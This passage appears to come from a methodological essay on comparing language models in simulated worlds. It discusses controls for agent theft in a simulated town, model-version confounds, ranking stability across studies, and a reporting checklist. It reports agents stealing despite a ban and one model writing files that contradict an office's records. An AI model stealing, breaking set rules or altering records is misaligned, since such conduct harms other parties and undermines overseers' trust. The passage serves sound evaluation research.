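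### Worlds where crime doesn't pay

Another control changes the town's mechanics so that a violation brings no benefit. For example, stolen credits could disappear instead of going to the thief, and punching could stop restoring influence. Everything else stays the same, including the ban.

If thefts fall to almost nothing when the reward is removed, the agents were probably stealing for the credits. If thefts continue, the agents may be stealing out of revenge, or because their roles or the tool's name suggest it. Comparing the drop across models could show that one model steals for gain and another for no practical reason. The second would worry an operator more, since removing the reward wouldn't stop it.

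The control can fail if the agents don't know about the change. An agent that still expects to receive ten credits has the usual motive for its first theft, so only later thefts are informative. Telling the agents in the prompt solves this, but it also makes the prompts differ, and the added sentence may make theft look like part of a test. Adding a matching sentence to the ordinary town's prompt, with the true payoff there, would keep the two versions similar.

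### One model under two names

Researchers can check their whole procedure by entering one model twice under different names, which the agents never see. Both sets of runs go through the same harness, judge and analysis as the other models' runs, so any difference between the two sets must come from chance or a fault in the procedure.

If the two sets of Gemini runs differ by 150 crimes on average, a gap of 120 between Gemini and Grok would be unremarkable. A single pair of sets may match by luck, so it helps to split existing runs in many ways. Ten runs of one model can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and a real difference between models should be larger than nearly all of the gaps between those groups. Entering the model again at the end of the study can also reveal whether its vendor changed it along the way. Comparing a model with itself can't detect a judge that is harsher on one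 model's writing than another's, because both sets of runs have the same style.

### Two versions of one model

A developer can train two copies of a model that differ only in one stage of safety training, then run both in the same town. It can attribute a difference in violations to that stage, at least in that town. This is the most direct way to learn what makes a model behave well. Outsiders can usually compare only released versions, which differ in many ways, including ability.

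An unplanned change of model version can also distort a comparison. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested ten models as single agents in simulated public offices, such as a hospital planning its staffing. When they later added a prompt that asked the agents to see what needed doing, they no longer had access to Claude Sonnet 4, so they used Sonnet 4.5. The other nine models behaved almost as they had under the earlier open-ended prompts. Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one outstanding problem in 87% of runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the office's records. The new version is a more likely cause than the new prompt, which barely affected the other nine models, but confirming this would require running Sonnet 4.5 with the old prompts.

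### Has the ranking of models held?

The studies that crossed several models with several setups give mixed results. GovSim's extra sentence about overfishing, for example, removed GPT-4-turbo's lead over GPT-4o-mini.

In Ye and colleagues' games between copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the plain persona and 23.0% with the bullet list, averaged over 30 runs each. DeepSeek's rate fell by only 1.3 points. If DeepSeek started between about 24% and 98.2%, it cooperated less than GPT-5.2 with the plain persona but more with the bullet list. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by only 2.5 points, because both reacted strongly to the bullets.

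The bullet list also changed the wording slightly. The plain version ends with "while staying competitive", which the bullet list turns into a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". This extra emphasis can't fully explain GPT-5.2's reaction, though, since the table had the same instruction and GPT-5.2 still cooperated almost as much as it did with the plain sentences.

The same researchers also simulated a social network of 100 agents that discussed AI regulation. Rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets into prose raised the share of replies and reposts directed at agents with a different opinion by about 5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and lowered it by about 7 for DeepSeek. A researcher who tested only one of these models and assumed the other would respond the same way would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

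Even with the same model, a change to the setup may not have the same effect twice. An earlier version of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported that showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five increased their tendency to interact with like-minded agents by 0.030, on a scale that runs up to 1. The later version reports an increase of 0.001. Both versions used 30 runs per condition, so other details of the simulation may have changed between them.

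Some changes to the setup do affect every model in the same direction. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in a dispute over Greenland, in more than 3,600 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. That supports a general claim about the prompt, but the models' ranking by aggression could still differ between prompts.

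Kozachek and Srivastava's results are the most informative about rankings, although their agents worked alone. They compared ten models in the simulated offices with the same models in an almost empty workspace. Spearman's rank correlation between the two settings (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.79 for how often a model produced something, such as a document, and 0.19 for how often it read the available records. The low correlation may be weak evidence about the models, because agents given an open-ended prompt read the records in 96.9% of office runs, which left very small differences to rank, and the almost empty workspace had only two files to read.

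In *SocialArena* (2026), model rankings agreed well between random halves of the data from the same social situation, such as family or romance, but only weakly between different situations. However, rankings for workplaces, neighbours and business resembled those for conflict, probably because many of those interactions involved conflict. A ranking of models by theft may therefore predict their behaviour in other disputes about resources, but be much less useful for predicting whether they flatter users.

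None of these studies counted crimes in a town that ran for weeks. Their results make it risky to assume that Emergence World's ranking would hold under a different prompt. But a gap as large as that between its Claude and Gemini worlds may well be more stable than the gaps between models that behave similarly.

### The case for one realistic setup

Some researchers would rather build one realistic setup than twenty artificial ones, because an average over prompts that nobody uses doesn't predict what a deployed system will do. Changing one part at a time can also create worlds that make no sense, such as a town with a police station and no crime. The choice of which setups to average over is also arbitrary.

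These are good reasons to prefer the difference in a named setup when that setup is a real deployment, but they are weaker when it is an invented town. Realism also makes causes harder to identify. Kozachek and Srivastava used files that only the agent could change because, in a live workplace, a researcher can't tell whether an agent acted on its own initiative or reacted to a new message.

A realistic setup also changes over time. Someone will reformat the prompt or update the harness, and GPT-5.2's reaction to a bullet list suggests that such edits could change a model's behaviour. The most useful test for an operator may be to run its real setup both as it is and with the small changes it is likely to undergo.

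Ye and colleagues suggest separating changes that matter to the claim from those that shouldn't. Whether like-minded people are already connected is a real feature of a social network, so a result that depends on it still holds for networks of that kind, whereas one that depends on bullet points is a product of the implementation. To the objection that every research method is sensitive to such choices, they reply that this is why other fields have developed checks. In response to concerns about the resources these checks take, they say that an exploratory study needs fewer of them than one that will guide policy, as long as it lists what it didn't test.

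### What to report

Readers need to know how a comparison was run to judge whether the model caused a difference. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which compares models in games that mix cooperation and competition, sets a good example by listing the exact name used to request each model and whether reasoning was on. The following list is a reasonable minimum to report for a simulated world.

| Report | Error it prevents |
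|---|---|
| The target: one named setup, or an average over a stated range | Presenting behaviour in one town as a general trait |
| Each model's exact version, reasoning mode and dates of use | Treating two different models as one |
| All prompts, roles, rules and tool descriptions | Blaming the model for something the designers invited |
| Harness settings, including what happens to errors and unreadable replies | Counting technical failures as restraint or misconduct |
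| Which model ran each agent | Overlooking provocation by the neighbours |
| The codebook, with the date it was fixed | Choosing a definition that suits the results |
| The judge's error rates for each model | Mistaking the judge's bias for the model's behaviour |
| Days alive, opportunities and results of a competence check | Mistaking inactivity or early death for good behaviour |
| The outcome of every run, including discarded ones | Relying on a lucky or unusually dramatic run |
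| The rate for every combination of model and setup, and a list of what stayed fixed | Hiding a reversal in an average, or assuming that an untested change wouldn't matter |
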